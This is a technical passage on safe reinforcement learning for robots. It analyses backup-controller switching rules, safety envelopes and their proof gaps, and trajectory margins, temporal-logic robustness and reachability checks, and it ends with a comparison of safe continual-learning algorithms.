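The backup's actions also go into the learner's training data. The learner's action is the sum of F·s and the network's output, and only the network is trained, so F·s is first subtracted from the backup's action. Suppose F·s is −8 N in some state and the backup applies −14 N. The training record then lists −6 N as the network's action, along with the reward and next state that followed the backup's push. The network later trains on a random mixture of these records and records of its own actions.

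### A nearer target and a temporary ellipsoid

If the backup takes over in state s(t), it steers towards χ·s(t), where χ is a number between −1 and 1, rather than straight for the centre. With χ = 0.3, each position, angle and velocity in the target is 30 per cent of its value at takeover. The error is e(k) = s(k) − χ·s(t), and the backup's action is a matrix K times this error.

The backup measures its distance from the target as e′Me, with a matrix M of its own. A solver looks for K and M such that

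e(k+1)′M e(k+1) ≤ β·e(k)′M e(k)

for a chosen β between 0 and 1, so the distance shrinks by at least the factor β at each step. M also has to stay close to P, in the sense that x′Px < x′Mx < η·x′Px for every nonzero x, with η slightly above 1.

At takeover the error is (1 − χ)·s(t), so the distance starts at (1 − χ)²·s(t)′M s(t). All the states at this distance or less form an ellipsoid around the target, with the takeover state on its surface. Since the distance never grows, the plant stays in this temporary ellipsoid for the whole of the backup's turn. If the ellipsoid lies inside the safety envelope, the plant stays in the envelope too. The theorem gives a condition for this:

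(1 − χ)²·η·ε + χ²·ε ≤ 0.5.

To see where it comes from, write any state in the temporary ellipsoid as x = e + χ·s(t). A standard inequality gives

x′Px ≤ 2·e′Pe + 2χ²·s(t)′P s(t).

Because M lies between P and ηP, e′Pe is at most (1 − χ)²·η·s(t)′P s(t). If s(t)′P s(t) is at most ε, then x′Px is at most twice the left-hand side of the condition. The condition therefore keeps x′Px at or below 1.

With ε = 0.65 and η = 1.2, setting χ = 0.3 gives a left-hand side of 0.382 + 0.059 = 0.441, which satisfies the condition, while χ = 0.2 gives 0.499 + 0.026 = 0.525, which does not. The smaller χ puts the target closer to the centre, but it also puts the takeover state further from the target and makes the ellipsoid larger. Cao and colleagues use η = 1.1 and χ = 0.25 on the cart-pole, which gives a left-hand side of 0.409.

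A failed condition does not mean that the plant will leave the envelope, because the factor of 2 in the derivation is generous. The square root of x′Px behaves like a length, so it is at most

[(1 − χ)·√η + χ]·√ε.

For χ = 0.2 this is 0.868, whose square is 0.753. The ellipsoid that failed the condition does fit inside the envelope, although the theorem as stated can't prove it.

#### How long the backup needs

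After τ steps the distance is at most β^τ times its starting value d₀. To bring it down to a chosen δ, the dwell time must satisfy

τ ≥ ln(δ/d₀) / ln β.

In the example with χ = 0.3, d₀ is at most 0.382. With β = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a dwell time of 12.7 steps, so the backup must run for 13 steps, or 0.43 seconds at thirty steps a second. By then s′Ps is at most about 0.31, and the learner resumes control of the plant with some room for error. Halving δ to 0.05 raises the dwell time to 20 steps.

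The published settings guarantee less room. The appendix lists what appears to be β under the letter α, with values of 0.95 for the cart-pole and 0.99 for the four-legged robot. Over ten steps, these shrink the distance by 40 per cent and 10 per cent. For the robot, the theorem would allow the learner to regain control with s′Ps at 0.598, just below the threshold of 0.6. The real robot may well move toward the target faster than the theorem guarantees.

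### Model errors and late solutions

The backup's model is also imperfect, and the theorem assumes a limit κ on its errors. The effect of this limit is easiest to see in lengths. If the backup shrinks the distance by a factor ρ per step on its own model, the contraction on the real plant holds when

√ρ + √(κη) ≤ √β.

With κ = 0.02, η = 1.1 and β = 0.95, ρ can be at most 0.68. The backup must therefore remove at least 32 per cent of the distance per step on its model to guarantee a 5 per cent reduction per step on the plant. A larger κ requires a more forceful backup. The theorem has no condition for checking whether the actuator can deliver that force.

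κ is difficult to choose in advance when the system is meant to cope with surprises. The robot's matrix A(s) changes only with its roll, pitch and yaw, and its B is constant. Ice underfoot and a load on its back change neither matrix, so κ has to be large enough to cover their effects.

The proof also has a gap. The stated assumption limits how much the model error can change from one state to another, but the proof requires the error to be zero at the target, which is often false. For example, when the cart is motionless at the centre of the track with its pole leaning at 0.15 radians, s′Ps is 0.64, so the backup takes over. With χ = 0.25, its target is the same cart with the pole leaning at 0.0375 radians. If the plant reached that target, e would be zero, the backup would apply no force, and gravity would tip the pole further. The distance from the target would then grow from zero, violating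 the contraction inequality. The inequality may still hold farther from the target, but the dwell-time formula is unreliable for small values of δ.

K and M also have to be ready in time. The conditions on them form a matrix inequality that depends on the takeover state, so the computer has to solve it repeatedly while the plant runs. Cao and colleagues report solution times of 10 to 40 milliseconds and call them negligible, but their control period is 33 milliseconds. Mao and colleagues later wrote a faster solver for similar inequalities, which took 14 milliseconds on a desktop computer, 33 on a mini PC, 36 on an Nvidia Jetson board and 150 on a Raspberry Pi. On the Raspberry Pi, the newest gains would be for a state more than four control periods old. Solving in parallel ensures that the backup has some gains at takeover, but not that they are the gains for the takeover state, which the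 theorem requires.

A solver can also return inaccurate matrices or find no solution. Mao and colleagues found the default solver in their Python toolbox unstable and switched to another. Cao and colleagues got more consistent results from MATLAB but used Python on the robot, partly because passing data between the two programs would have added delay.

### The state at takeover

The backup controller takes over when s′Ps is at or above ε, but the proof of the containment condition assumes that s′Ps is at or below ε at takeover. Both conditions hold only if s′Ps is exactly ε. With continuous monitoring, s′Ps would pass through ε as the state left the region, but with sampling it can jump past ε between measurements.

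Suppose ε is 0.65 and the value jumps from just below it to 0.8 between two samples. With χ = 0.3 and η = 1.2, the left-hand side of the condition becomes 0.470 + 0.072 = 0.542, so the condition fails. The condition holds for takeover values up to about 0.74. The sharper bound based on lengths raises this limit to about 0.88, so the ellipsoid still fits at 0.8. Neither calculation limits the size of the jump.

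The gap in the proof would be harmless if the learner satisfied the one-step reward condition, because with the cart-pole's α of 0.87 the value could then rise from 0.65 to at most 0.70 in one step. But a learner that reliably satisfied that condition would not need a backup controller.

An untrained network can do much worse. In the linear model of the cart-pole, starting from rest at the centre, two 25 N pushes in the same direction raise s′Ps to 0.46 and then to about 2.5. The monitor would accept the first value, but by the next check the plant would be far outside the envelope. Neither safety limit would be broken yet, since the cart would be only 3 cm from the centre and the pole would be leaning less than 4 degrees. But the pole would be falling at almost 4 radians per second, and the theorem would no longer guarantee that the backup could recover.

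Designers can close this gap by capping the network's output. On the linear model, a network force of u newtons adds at most 0.027·u to the square root of s′Ps, while F·s shrinks it. With the cart-pole settings, a cap just under 5 N would keep every takeover value within the range where the containment condition holds. This figure makes no allowance for model errors. Cao and colleagues let the designer scale the network's output, but they present this as a trade-off between performance and ease of analysis, and their theorem does not require it.

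Measurement errors have the same effect as a jump. If a motionless pole leans at 0.165 radians and the sensor reads 0.145, the monitor computes 0.59 and leaves the learner in control, although the true value is 0.77. On walking robots, part of the state is an estimate. In *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments*, Cai, Mao and colleagues (2025) obtain the height of the robot's body from a Kalman filter, which combines noisy readings with a model of the motion.

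### Buffer zones in Real-DRL

Real-DRL (Mao et al., 2025) bases the switch on the safety limits themselves instead of s′Ps. It multiplies every limit by a factor q to get a smaller inner region, and the backup takes over when the system leaves that region. The strip between the inner region and the real limits is a *buffer zone*. On the physical robot, body height may differ from the command by up to 0.12 m. With q = 0.6, the backup takes over at a deviation of 0.072 m, which leaves a buffer of 0.048 m.

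The required width of the strip depends on how far the plant can travel before the backup takes effect. The same robot's speed may differ from the command by 0.6 m/s, so the strip for speed is 0.24 m/s wide. At the design's maximum acceleration of 10 m/s², the speed changes by 0.33 m/s in one control period, so one extreme action could carry the robot across the whole strip. The theorem does not tie the strip's width to the delay or to the largest possible action.

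The switching rule has several versions. In the main text of the Real-DRL paper, the backup activates when the previous state was in the inner region and the present one is exactly on its boundary, which almost never happens with sampled states. In the pseudocode, it activates for any state outside the inner region. In the earlier framework by Cai and colleagues, it activates when the previous state was in the inner region and the present one is in the strip. Taken literally, this rule leaves the learner in control if the state jumps over the strip. The pseudocode version is the safest, but its guarantee does not cover a state that has already passed the real limits.

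Real-DRL returns control to the learner as soon as the state re-enters the inner region, without a fixed dwell time. This shortens the interruption, but the learner may resume at the region's edge and trigger the backup again a step later.

The Real-DRL theorem repairs two weaknesses of the earlier one. It includes the actuator's limits, and it bounds the size of the model error directly, so the error no longer has to vanish at the target. The distance then follows

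e(k+1)′M e(k+1) < β·e(k)′M e(k) + c,

where c grows in proportion to the bound on the model error. In the long run the distance may stay as high as c/(1 − β), so the theorem also requires this leftover to be small enough for the state to end up in the inner region.

The published settings for the physical robot do not meet the theorem's conditions, so the theorem does not cover the experiment as printed. The backup's temporary region extends 0.3 of each limit on either side of the target. With q = 0.6 and χ = 0.3, the takeover state is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of the limit away from the target, so the backup starts outside that region. Another part of the appendix gives q = 0.3, which would put the start inside the region but lower the permitted leftover to 0.49, below the 0.77 that the other settings produce. A misprint may explain the conflict.

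If the model error appears to exceed its bound, Real-DRL adds a correcting action. It estimates the error from the previous step, so a sudden change goes uncorrected for at least one step. The correction can also cancel only the part of the error that the actuators can reach, and a cart-pole, for example, has four state variables but only one control force. The theorem's condition on actuator limits covers the backup's ordinary action without the correction.

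### CogRun and the safety limit

*Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, 2026) presents CogRun, a framework for ground robots that learn in unfamiliar terrain. As written, its switching rule gives control to the learner whenever the state is in the safety set and to the backup controller otherwise. The rule has no buffer zone or dwell time, and the paper does not prove a theorem for it.

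In the forest experiments, the robot had to stay at least 1.2 m from obstacles. Under the rule, the learner is still in control at 1.21 m and the backup takes over at 1.19 m, after the robot has broken the limit. Elsewhere the paper describes a backup that steps in when the learner risks a violation. The two descriptions agree only if the limit already includes a safety margin. The distance limit does, since a robot 1.19 m from a tree has not hit it. A margin is less obvious in the other limit, which lets the body's height vary by 0.15 m around 0.3 m.

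Such a rule can at best guarantee that the plant returns to the safety set after a short excursion. Even this requires a backup that can recover from every state the learner might reach just outside the set. Fast monitoring helps because the plant moves less between checks. Cai and colleagues run the monitor and the backup at 200 Hz or more and the learner at 10 to 20 Hz. A robot moving at 1 m/s covers 5 cm between the learner's actions at 20 Hz, but only 5 mm between checks at 200 Hz.

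CogRun also changes the learner's action before the robot reaches a limit. It mixes the network's output with an average of the actions that the backup took in similar situations, giving that average a weight of s′Ps, capped at 1. At the edge of the envelope, the robot follows the average alone. This probably makes violations rarer, but an average of safe actions can be unsafe. If the backup once passed a tree on the left and once on the right, the average may steer straight at it.

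| Design | The backup takes over when | The learner resumes | What the design can guarantee | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeC-Learning Machine | s′Ps is at or above ε | After a fixed dwell time | The plant stays in the envelope if it is close enough to ε at takeover | How far past ε one action can carry the plant |
| Real-DRL | The state leaves the inner region | Once the state is back in the inner region | The plant stays within the real limits and returns to the inner region | Whether the buffer zone is wide enough for the largest jump |
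| CogRun | The state is outside the safety set | Once the state is back in the safety set | At best, a return after a violation | Whether the backup can recover from outside the set |

The strength of the guarantee does not determine how well a system performs. In forest-path trials by Cai and colleagues, a robot lost its balance in 7 of 20 runs with Real-DRL and in none with CogRun.

### Why the learner may still be unsafe

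A backup controller's guarantee, like an action filter's, holds for any learned policy whose actions stay within the range that the design allows for. A network that output random actions within that range would have the same guarantee as a well-trained one, but the backup would be active more often.

Training with a backup can even leave the learner with little data on its own actions in the states that matter most. In the SeC-Learning Machine, the learner normally has no control while s′Ps is above ε, so nearly all the training records from that region contain the backup's actions. The learning algorithm uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how much future reward each action will bring, and it moves the policy toward actions with high estimates. Above the threshold, the critic must estimate the value of the learner's actions mostly from the results of the backup's actions. It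 may rate a dangerous action highly because that action was never tried in those states.

Training more on the backup's records does not solve this problem. Mao and colleagues keep those records in a separate store and draw a larger share of each training batch from it as s′Ps rises. How much the share grows depends on the settings. In their simulation of rough terrain, it rises from 5 per cent at the centre of the envelope to 6 per cent at the edge. A larger share would give the learner more examples of successful recoveries, but no examples of what its own actions would have done.

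The backup can also cancel the penalty for risky behaviour. In Real-DRL, the safety reward for the physical robot is the drop in a quantity like s′Ps from one step to the next. If the learner lets that quantity rise from 0.2 to 0.65, it loses 0.45 in reward. When the backup brings the quantity back to 0.2, a gain of 0.45 is recorded. Apart from discounting, the loss and gain cancel, whereas without the backup the robot might have fallen.

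Cai and colleagues counter this by subtracting a penalty for every step on which the backup is active. The penalty discourages the learner from approaching the limit, so takeovers should become rarer as training goes on. A decline in takeovers then means that the policy avoids the limit from the states it usually encounters. If a kick or a patch of ice puts the robot near the limit, the learner has had little practice in moving it back to safety.

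## Checking trajectories and phase plots

A real system may not meet every condition of a safety theorem. Some backup controllers, for example, have been published with settings that don't meet them all. Engineers therefore also check recorded runs against the safety limits and repeat the check after each update. They can check the learned policy alone or the whole system with its backup, as long as the log records which of the two produced the run.

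### The procedure

1. Write down every safety limit before the test. If a limit depends on a command, fix the command too. Cao and colleagues let their four-legged robot's speed differ from the commanded speed by as much as the command itself. An error of 0.4 m/s is therefore acceptable at a command of 0.6 m/s and a violation at 0.35 m/s.
2. Save a copy of the policy and pause its training during the test. Otherwise one run mixes several policies.
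3. Record every variable that has a limit, at every control step, together with the time, the action and any known disturbance.
4. For each limit, subtract the size of the variable from the limit at every step. Keep the smallest result, which is the run's *margin* for that limit, and the time at which it occurs. A negative margin means a violation. To compare metres with radians, divide each margin by its limit.
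5. Mark which controller was in charge at each step. The state alone does not settle this. In the SeC-Learning Machine, the backup keeps control for its full dwell time, so a state near the centre may belong to either controller.
6. After each update, run the new copy from the same starts with the same disturbances, and compare the margins start by start.

A violation is persisting if the margin is negative before and after the update, and emerging if the margin turns from positive to negative. On a physical plant, nobody can reproduce the disturbances exactly, so each starting state needs several runs.

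### An update that changes one gain

A small plant that can be solved by hand shows why the choice of starts matters. A cart has position x in metres and velocity v in metres per second, the controller sets its acceleration a directly, and the only limit is |x| ≤ 1. The old policy is

a = −2x − 3v,

and an update changes it to

a = −2x − 1.5v.

The term −2x pulls the cart toward the centre and the term in v brakes it, so the update halves the braking.

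Suppose the cart starts at x = 0.5 with an outward velocity of 2. Under the old policy its position is

x(t) = 3e^(−t) − 2.5e^(−2t).

The velocity reaches zero when e^(−t) = 0.6, about half a second into the run, and the position is then 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.90. Under the updated policy the motion is a damped oscillation,

x(t) = e^(−0.75t)·(0.5 cos 1.2t + 1.98 sin 1.2t),

which peaks at about 1.07 after 0.64 seconds.

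| Start (x, v) | Policy | Greatest distance from centre | Margin | Time beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | Old | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| (0.5, 0) | Updated | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| (0.5, 2) | Old | 0.90 | 0.10 | None |
| (0.5, 2) | Updated | 1.07 | −0.07 | From 0.39 s to 0.92 s |

Tests that always start the cart from rest will not reveal the violation that the update introduced. From rest, the cart is never further from the centre than at the start, so both policies have the same margin. The only hint of the problem is that the cart overshoots the centre by 7 cm under the updated policy and never crosses it under the old one.

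From (0.5, 2), the updated policy also brings the cart back to the centre sooner, which a learning algorithm could reward. The cart is back after 2.4 seconds, when under the old policy it is still 25 cm away.

#### Time plots and phase plots

A time plot of x, with lines at 1 and −1, shows when and how often the cart crosses a limit and how long it stays outside. For the updated policy, the plot shows one excursion of about half a second.

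A phase plot puts x on the horizontal axis and v on the vertical one, so the limits on x appear as two vertical lines. The cart is moving right where a curve is above the horizontal axis and left where it is below, so each turning point lies on the axis. The old policy's curves run into the origin without circling it, whereas the updated policy's curves spiral in. A steady oscillation would appear as a closed loop. The plot has no time axis, so five milliseconds beyond the limit can look the same as five minutes.

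The phase plot is better at showing which starts lead to a violation. Consider the trajectory that just touches the limit, arriving at x = 1 with zero velocity. Traced backwards from there, it passes x = 0.5 at a velocity of 2.41 under the old policy and 1.79 under the updated one. For outward starts from x = 0.5, this gives three ranges:

- up to 1.79 m/s, both policies are safe;
- between 1.79 and 2.41 m/s, only the old policy is safe;
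- above 2.41 m/s, both policies break the limit.

One curve can divide the plot in this way because the plant has only two state variables. With a fixed policy and no disturbances, its trajectories cannot cross.

From some starting states, no policy can prevent a violation. Wei and Liu's *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2021) gives the example of a car closing on the vehicle ahead too fast to stop. If the cart can brake at up to 10 m/s², it needs v²/20 metres to stop, so from x = 0.5 it can stop in time only at speeds up to 3.16 m/s. Between 2.41 and 3.16 m/s, both policies fail but a better one could succeed. Drawing the curve x + v²/20 = 1 on the phase plot separates the starts where a policy could succeed from those where none can.

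### Errors in reading a plot

#### Four variables on two axes

The cart-pole has four state variables, and a phase plot shows two of them. In the simplest envelope, P is the identity matrix, so s′Ps is the sum of the four squares and must not exceed 1. The state (0.8, 0, 0.8, 0) gives 1.28, so it is outside the envelope. In a plot of the first two variables, it appears at (0.8, 0), inside the unit circle.

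A plot of the first and third variables would reveal this error, but plotting every pair is not always enough. The state (0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55) has s′Ps = 1.21, which is also outside, yet it lies inside the circle in all six possible plots. Trajectories may also seem to cross in such plots when the variables not shown differ. The reliable check is to compute s′Ps from all four variables and plot it against time.

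#### Slices and projections

When the ellipsoid is tilted, there are two different ways to draw it. A *slice* contains the states in the ellipsoid whose unplotted variables are all zero. A *projection* is the ellipsoid's whole shadow, which contains every plotted pair that some choice of the other variables would put inside. If P₁₁ is the block of P for the plotted variables, P₂₂ the block for the others, and P₁₂ and P₂₁ the blocks that link them, the slice uses the matrix P₁₁ and the projection uses

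P₁₁ − P₁₂·P₂₂⁻¹·P₂₁.

The difference can be large. For the cart-pole of Cao and colleagues, a slice at zero velocity with the pole upright ends about 0.27 m from the centre. The projection onto position reaches at least 0.73 m, because a cart at that distance with an upright pole is still inside the envelope if it is rolling inward at 1.2 m/s.

A point outside the projection is outside the envelope, but a point inside the projection may be outside the envelope too. With a slice, unless the hidden variables are zero, a point that appears inside the envelope may be outside it, and vice versa. Designers also need the projection to check that an envelope fits inside the safety set. The ellipsoid's greatest extent along one variable is the square root of that variable's diagonal entry in the inverse of P, and Cao and colleagues use this inverse in their design condition. For a position limit of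 0.9 m, the entry must be at most 0.81.

#### Missing limits and two kinds of boundary

A plot can also leave out a limit. The limits for the four-legged robot cover yaw, yaw rate, forward speed and body height, but the main comparison by Cao and colleagues plots only height and speed. A robot could stay within both of those limits while turning too fast. Margins for all four limits would fit in one row of a table.

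A trajectory can leave the envelope without breaking a limit. Cao and colleagues judge their cart-pole plots by the envelope, so "unsafe" there doesn't necessarily mean that the cart left the track or the pole fell.

#### Between the samples

The plant may cross a limit and return between two logged samples. If a logger records the updated policy's run from (0.5, 2) once a second, the first three recorded positions are 0.50, 0.96 and 0.22, all within the limit. Fainekos and Pappas (2007), in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications*, therefore require the margin at the samples to exceed the distance the plant could move between them.

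If a cart's speed never exceeds V and its position is recorded every h seconds, the cart is never more than V·h/2 from a recorded position, because every moment is within h/2 of a sample. At 2 m/s and one sample per second, that distance is 1 m, which is too large to rule out a violation between samples. At thirty samples per second, it is 3.3 cm, so the old policy's 10 cm margin from (0.5, 2) is enough to rule one out.

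The bound on speed has to come from physics, because the log contains no speeds between samples. *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the smoothness assumptions behind this approach as strong. A collision, for example, can change a robot's velocity almost instantly and invalidate a bound on its acceleration. The paper also says that a common alternative, treating the signal as constant between samples, can be too coarse.

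### Margins from temporal logic

Many safety requirements involve time, such as "after a disturbance, return to the centre within three seconds". *Temporal logic* is a formal language for such requirements, and its *robustness* score extends the margin to all of them. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives the usual rules for calculating the score. For a requirement that a value stay below a limit, the score is the limit minus the value. For two requirements, the combined score is the smaller of their scores if both must hold, or the larger if either is enough. "Always" takes the smallest score over a time window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

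*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states as a theorem that a run satisfies the requirement if its score is positive and violates it if the score is negative. A score of exactly zero can mean either.

Suppose the cart must always stay within 1 m of the centre and must also come within 0.2 m of it in the first three seconds. From (0.5, 2), the old policy scores 0.10 for the first requirement. Its closest approach in three seconds is 0.14 m, so it scores 0.06 for the second. The updated policy scores −0.07 and 0.20. The combined score is the lower of the two, which is 0.06 for the old policy and −0.07 for the updated one. The old policy's 0.06 reflects its slow return, but a reader might mistake it for the distance to the safety limit, so each requirement's score should be reported as well.

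#### From one run to its neighbours

A positive score also applies to runs that nobody has recorded. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, show that if a tube is drawn around the recorded trajectory with a radius equal to its score, every trajectory that stays inside the tube also satisfies the requirement. In their example, two signals meet a specification, but one does so only barely, and a little bounded noise makes it fail. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) similarly proves that if the functions that define the limits have bounded slopes, the difference between two signals' scores is at most proportional to the largest deviation between the signals.

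To use the tube, a tester has to know how far apart trajectories from nearby starts can move. For the cart, changing the starting velocity by 1 m/s changes the position by at most 0.25 m under the old policy and 0.375 m under the updated one. The run from (0.5, 0) has a margin of 0.5 m under both policies, so it covers outward starting speeds up to 2 m/s under the old policy but only up to 1.33 m/s under the updated one. It therefore no longer covers the start at 2 m/s, where the violation emerged.

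The tube also explains why the old policy's safe run from (0.5, 2) did not guarantee a safe run after the update. The two policies' trajectories from that start differ by up to 0.29 m, almost three times the old margin. No such simple calculation exists for a neural-network policy, so a tester would need a bound on how sharply the policy and the plant respond to small changes.

Scoring a recorded run takes little computation, only minima and maxima over the log. Writing the requirements takes more care, because the score doesn't cover any that are left out. The standard score also depends only on the worst moment, so a peak of 1.07 m counts the same whether it lasts for one step or for a minute. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) uses a complementary score that measures slack in time. In the example, the old policy comes within 0.2 m of the centre after 2.65 seconds, 0.35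 seconds before the deadline. Neither score shows that the plant will stay safe after the recording ends.

### Long and short violations

For violations that do happen, the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps adds information about duration. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* calculates its measure, called EMCC, as follows:

1. In each trajectory, find the longest run of consecutive steps with a cost, and divide it by the length of the trajectory.
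2. In each batch of trajectories that the algorithm collects, keep the largest of these values.
3. Average the results over a chosen part of training, such as the first third. To focus on the most dangerous behaviour, average only the highest tenth.

In one of the paper's tasks, the reward pulls a moving point toward the centre of a forbidden circle. In the hardest version, the algorithms CPO and WCSAC both had a cost on 11 per cent of their training steps. In the last third of training, however, the measure was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, which means that in the worst batches WCSAC typically spent half an episode in the forbidden region without a break.

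A low value does not always mean that the policy is safe. In the same task, an algorithm called TRPO-Lag scored 0.19 in the last third, the lowest of the five algorithms. But its final policy had settled on a short route straight through the forbidden region, with an average cost of 9 per episode against a limit of 5. The paper therefore recommends reading the measure together with the curve of expected cost.

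Dividing by the length of the trajectory helps when unsafe episodes end early, because they otherwise accumulate little cost and look safe. But it can also hide a violation in a long run. At thirty samples a second, the updated policy's run from (0.5, 2) has 16 consecutive unsafe steps, which give a measure of 0.05 if the run lasts 10 seconds and 0.01 if it lasts 50. For a physical machine, the violation's duration in seconds is worth recording too.

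The calculation needs only a log of which steps were unsafe. If every unsafe step counts as 1, the result doesn't show how far the plant went past the limit, but the margin does. Brief violations also score as mild, which is wrong when crossing the limit even once means a collision.

### Bounding every trajectory at once

Margins describe recorded runs and, with a suitable bound, nearby ones. *Reachability analysis* covers a whole set of starting states. For each later step, it calculates a set that contains every state the plant could reach. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, every trajectory from those starting states is safe for the period analysed.

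Suppose the cart starts anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55 m, with an outward velocity between 1.9 and 2.1 m/s. The plant and the policy are linear, so the furthest excursion comes from a corner of this box of starting states, and checking the corners is enough. Under the old policy, the worst corner is (0.55, 2.1), from which the cart peaks at 0.97 m, so every start in the box is safe. Under the updated policy, even the centre of the box, (0.5, 2), breaks the limit.

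Neural networks and nonlinear plants have no such shortcut, so the tools calculate sets that are larger than necessary. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) points out that the result is inconclusive if these sets include an unsafe state, because the plant may never reach that state.

The excess can grow quickly. A simple tool might enclose the cart's possible states in an upright box at every step, with separate ranges for x and v. The box discards the relation between the two, so it includes combinations that no real trajectory has. Under the old policy, even with very short time steps, the box widens and crosses the 1 m limit after just under five seconds. By then, every real trajectory from the original box is within 3 cm of the centre. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early tools for learned policies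 often had large errors of this kind. CLIPPER, the tool that Akinwande and colleagues developed, also starts with boxes. If the check fails, it runs a second calculation that keeps the relations between variables and time steps, and it can divide the sets into smaller pieces.

They compared CLIPPER with five other tools on 12 standard problems, with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 time steps. CLIPPER completed ten, and the next best tool completed eight. On a wheeled-vehicle problem, the tools that succeeded took between 13 seconds and four and a half hours. No tool completed a quadrotor problem with 12 state variables or a spacecraft docking problem with only four, so the number of variables alone does not determine the difficulty. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reports better performance from combining the usual forward calculation with a backward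 one, which finds states that lead to a given set.

These results apply to a model of the plant. Akinwande and colleagues replaced continuous motion with short straight steps, so their certificates do not cover what happens between steps. The results account for friction missing from the model only if it fits within the disturbances the analysis allows. Their longest problem has 50 steps, while a full cart-pole episode has 1,500. In their formulation, a single neural network controls the plant, so analyzing a system with a backup controller would also require including the backup and the switching rule.

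Every policy update requires a new calculation. If the calculation takes seconds or minutes, it could run between episodes but would be too slow to run after every small change to the weights. If the result is inconclusive, engineers can divide the set of starting states further, keep using the previous policy, or rely instead on recorded runs from selected starting states.

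## Simulations in which the task or the dynamics change

In a simulator, researchers can damage and repair a robot as often as an experiment requires. Coursey and colleagues took advantage of this to compare eight learning algorithms on three controlled systems. An earlier paper, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025), had compared three algorithms on two of those systems.

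### Two runners and a robot arm

The first plant is the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner controlled by six joint torques. The second is a four-legged "ant" with eight torques and a speed limit of about 2.6 m/s. The ant loses both front legs or both back legs at once. Both plants go through the same eight stages of a million steps each: intact, no back, intact, no front, no back, intact, no front, intact. The policy still outputs torques for the missing joints, but they have no effect.

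Both runners earn more reward the faster they move forward, and they incur a cost of 1 for each time step above the speed limit. A policy that barely moves therefore incurs no cost, so a low cost means little without the reward.

The third plant is a robot arm that turns off a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats all three tasks, with two million steps for each. A mug is placed at random between the gripper and its goal, and the policy receives the mug's position. Coursey and colleagues first tried a standard sequence of ten tasks, but algorithms of this type could not reliably solve most of them in the available time, even without a mug in the way.

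The changes are deliberately drastic. Coursey and colleagues (2025) found that a single policy could learn to handle every condition when only the mass or the friction changed. The results therefore apply better to a robot that breaks than to one whose joints slowly wear.

### How the algorithms handle cost and memory

The baseline is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much one update can change the probabilities of actions and does not account for cost. The other seven algorithms add ways to handle cost, earlier tasks, or both.

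#### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced CPO, which builds the cost limit into each update. If π is the current policy, the next one should

maximise E[A(s, a)] subject to J(π) + E[C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and D ≤ δ.

A(s, a) is the *advantage* of an action, which is how much more reward it brings than the current policy would average from that state. C(s, a) is the same quantity for cost, J(π) is the current policy's expected discounted cost, and d is the limit. D measures the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities, and δ caps it. The averages run over states that the current policy visits and actions that the new one would take, so the algorithm can estimate them before running the new policy. If J(π) is 20, d is 25 and γ is 0.99, the new policy's actions may have an average cost advantage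 of at most 0.05 per step.

The estimate is only good for small changes, because a new policy visits different states. Achiam and colleagues prove that the next policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the added term is 1,400·ε. Even a modest ε of 0.1 gives a bound of 165 for a limit of 25, although the discounted cost can never exceed 100 when each step costs at most 1. In practice CPO usually does much better than this worst case, but the theorem does not explain why.

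#### Lagrangian penalties

PPO-Lag maximises the reward minus a multiplier λ times the cost. It raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. CPPO-PID sets λ from the current excess over the limit, the accumulated past excess and the latest rise in cost. The accumulated term cannot fall below zero, so a long period within the limit reduces it to zero. When the task then changes, λ may be close to zero and has to increase again, mostly after the violations have begun.

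#### Elastic weight consolidation and its variants

To penalise changes to important weights, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) saves every weight θᵢ* and an importance score Fᵢ at the end of each task. During later tasks it adds

½·w·Σ Fᵢ·(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

to the quantity that training minimises, with w setting the strength. On the cheetah, w is about 12.9. Moving a weight by 0.1 then costs 0.26 if its importance is 4, and only 0.0006 if its importance is 0.01.

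The score Fᵢ is high when a small change in the weight would strongly alter the probabilities of the actions the policy took. It doesn't depend on reward or cost, so EWC preserves whatever the policy was doing at the end of the task, including breaking the speed limit. According to *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, EWC also implicitly assumes that one set of weights can be best for all tasks. That assumption is doubtful for the damaged runners, because a cheetah without its back leg has to crawl.

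Coursey and colleagues propose two variants. *Safe EWC* subtracts five times the cost from the reward. *Cost-Fisher EWC* (CF-EWC) leaves the reward unchanged and divides each sample's contribution to Fᵢ by 1 plus its cost, which lets the weights behind unsafe actions change more freely. This correction is mild, since an unsafe step on the runners still counts half as much as a safe one, and it does not push those weights in a safer direction.

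The eighth algorithm, experience replay, mixes stored steps from earlier tasks into each update in equal proportion with new ones.

### Results

Each figure is an average over five random seeds and all of a plant's tasks. "Forgetting" is the drop in reward between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next, as a fraction of the reward gained in training. "Total cost" is the cost per visit to a task.

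| Algorithm | Cheetah: final reward | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: total cost | Ant: total cost | Arm: success rate | Arm: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 9,181 | 0.89 | 112,210 |
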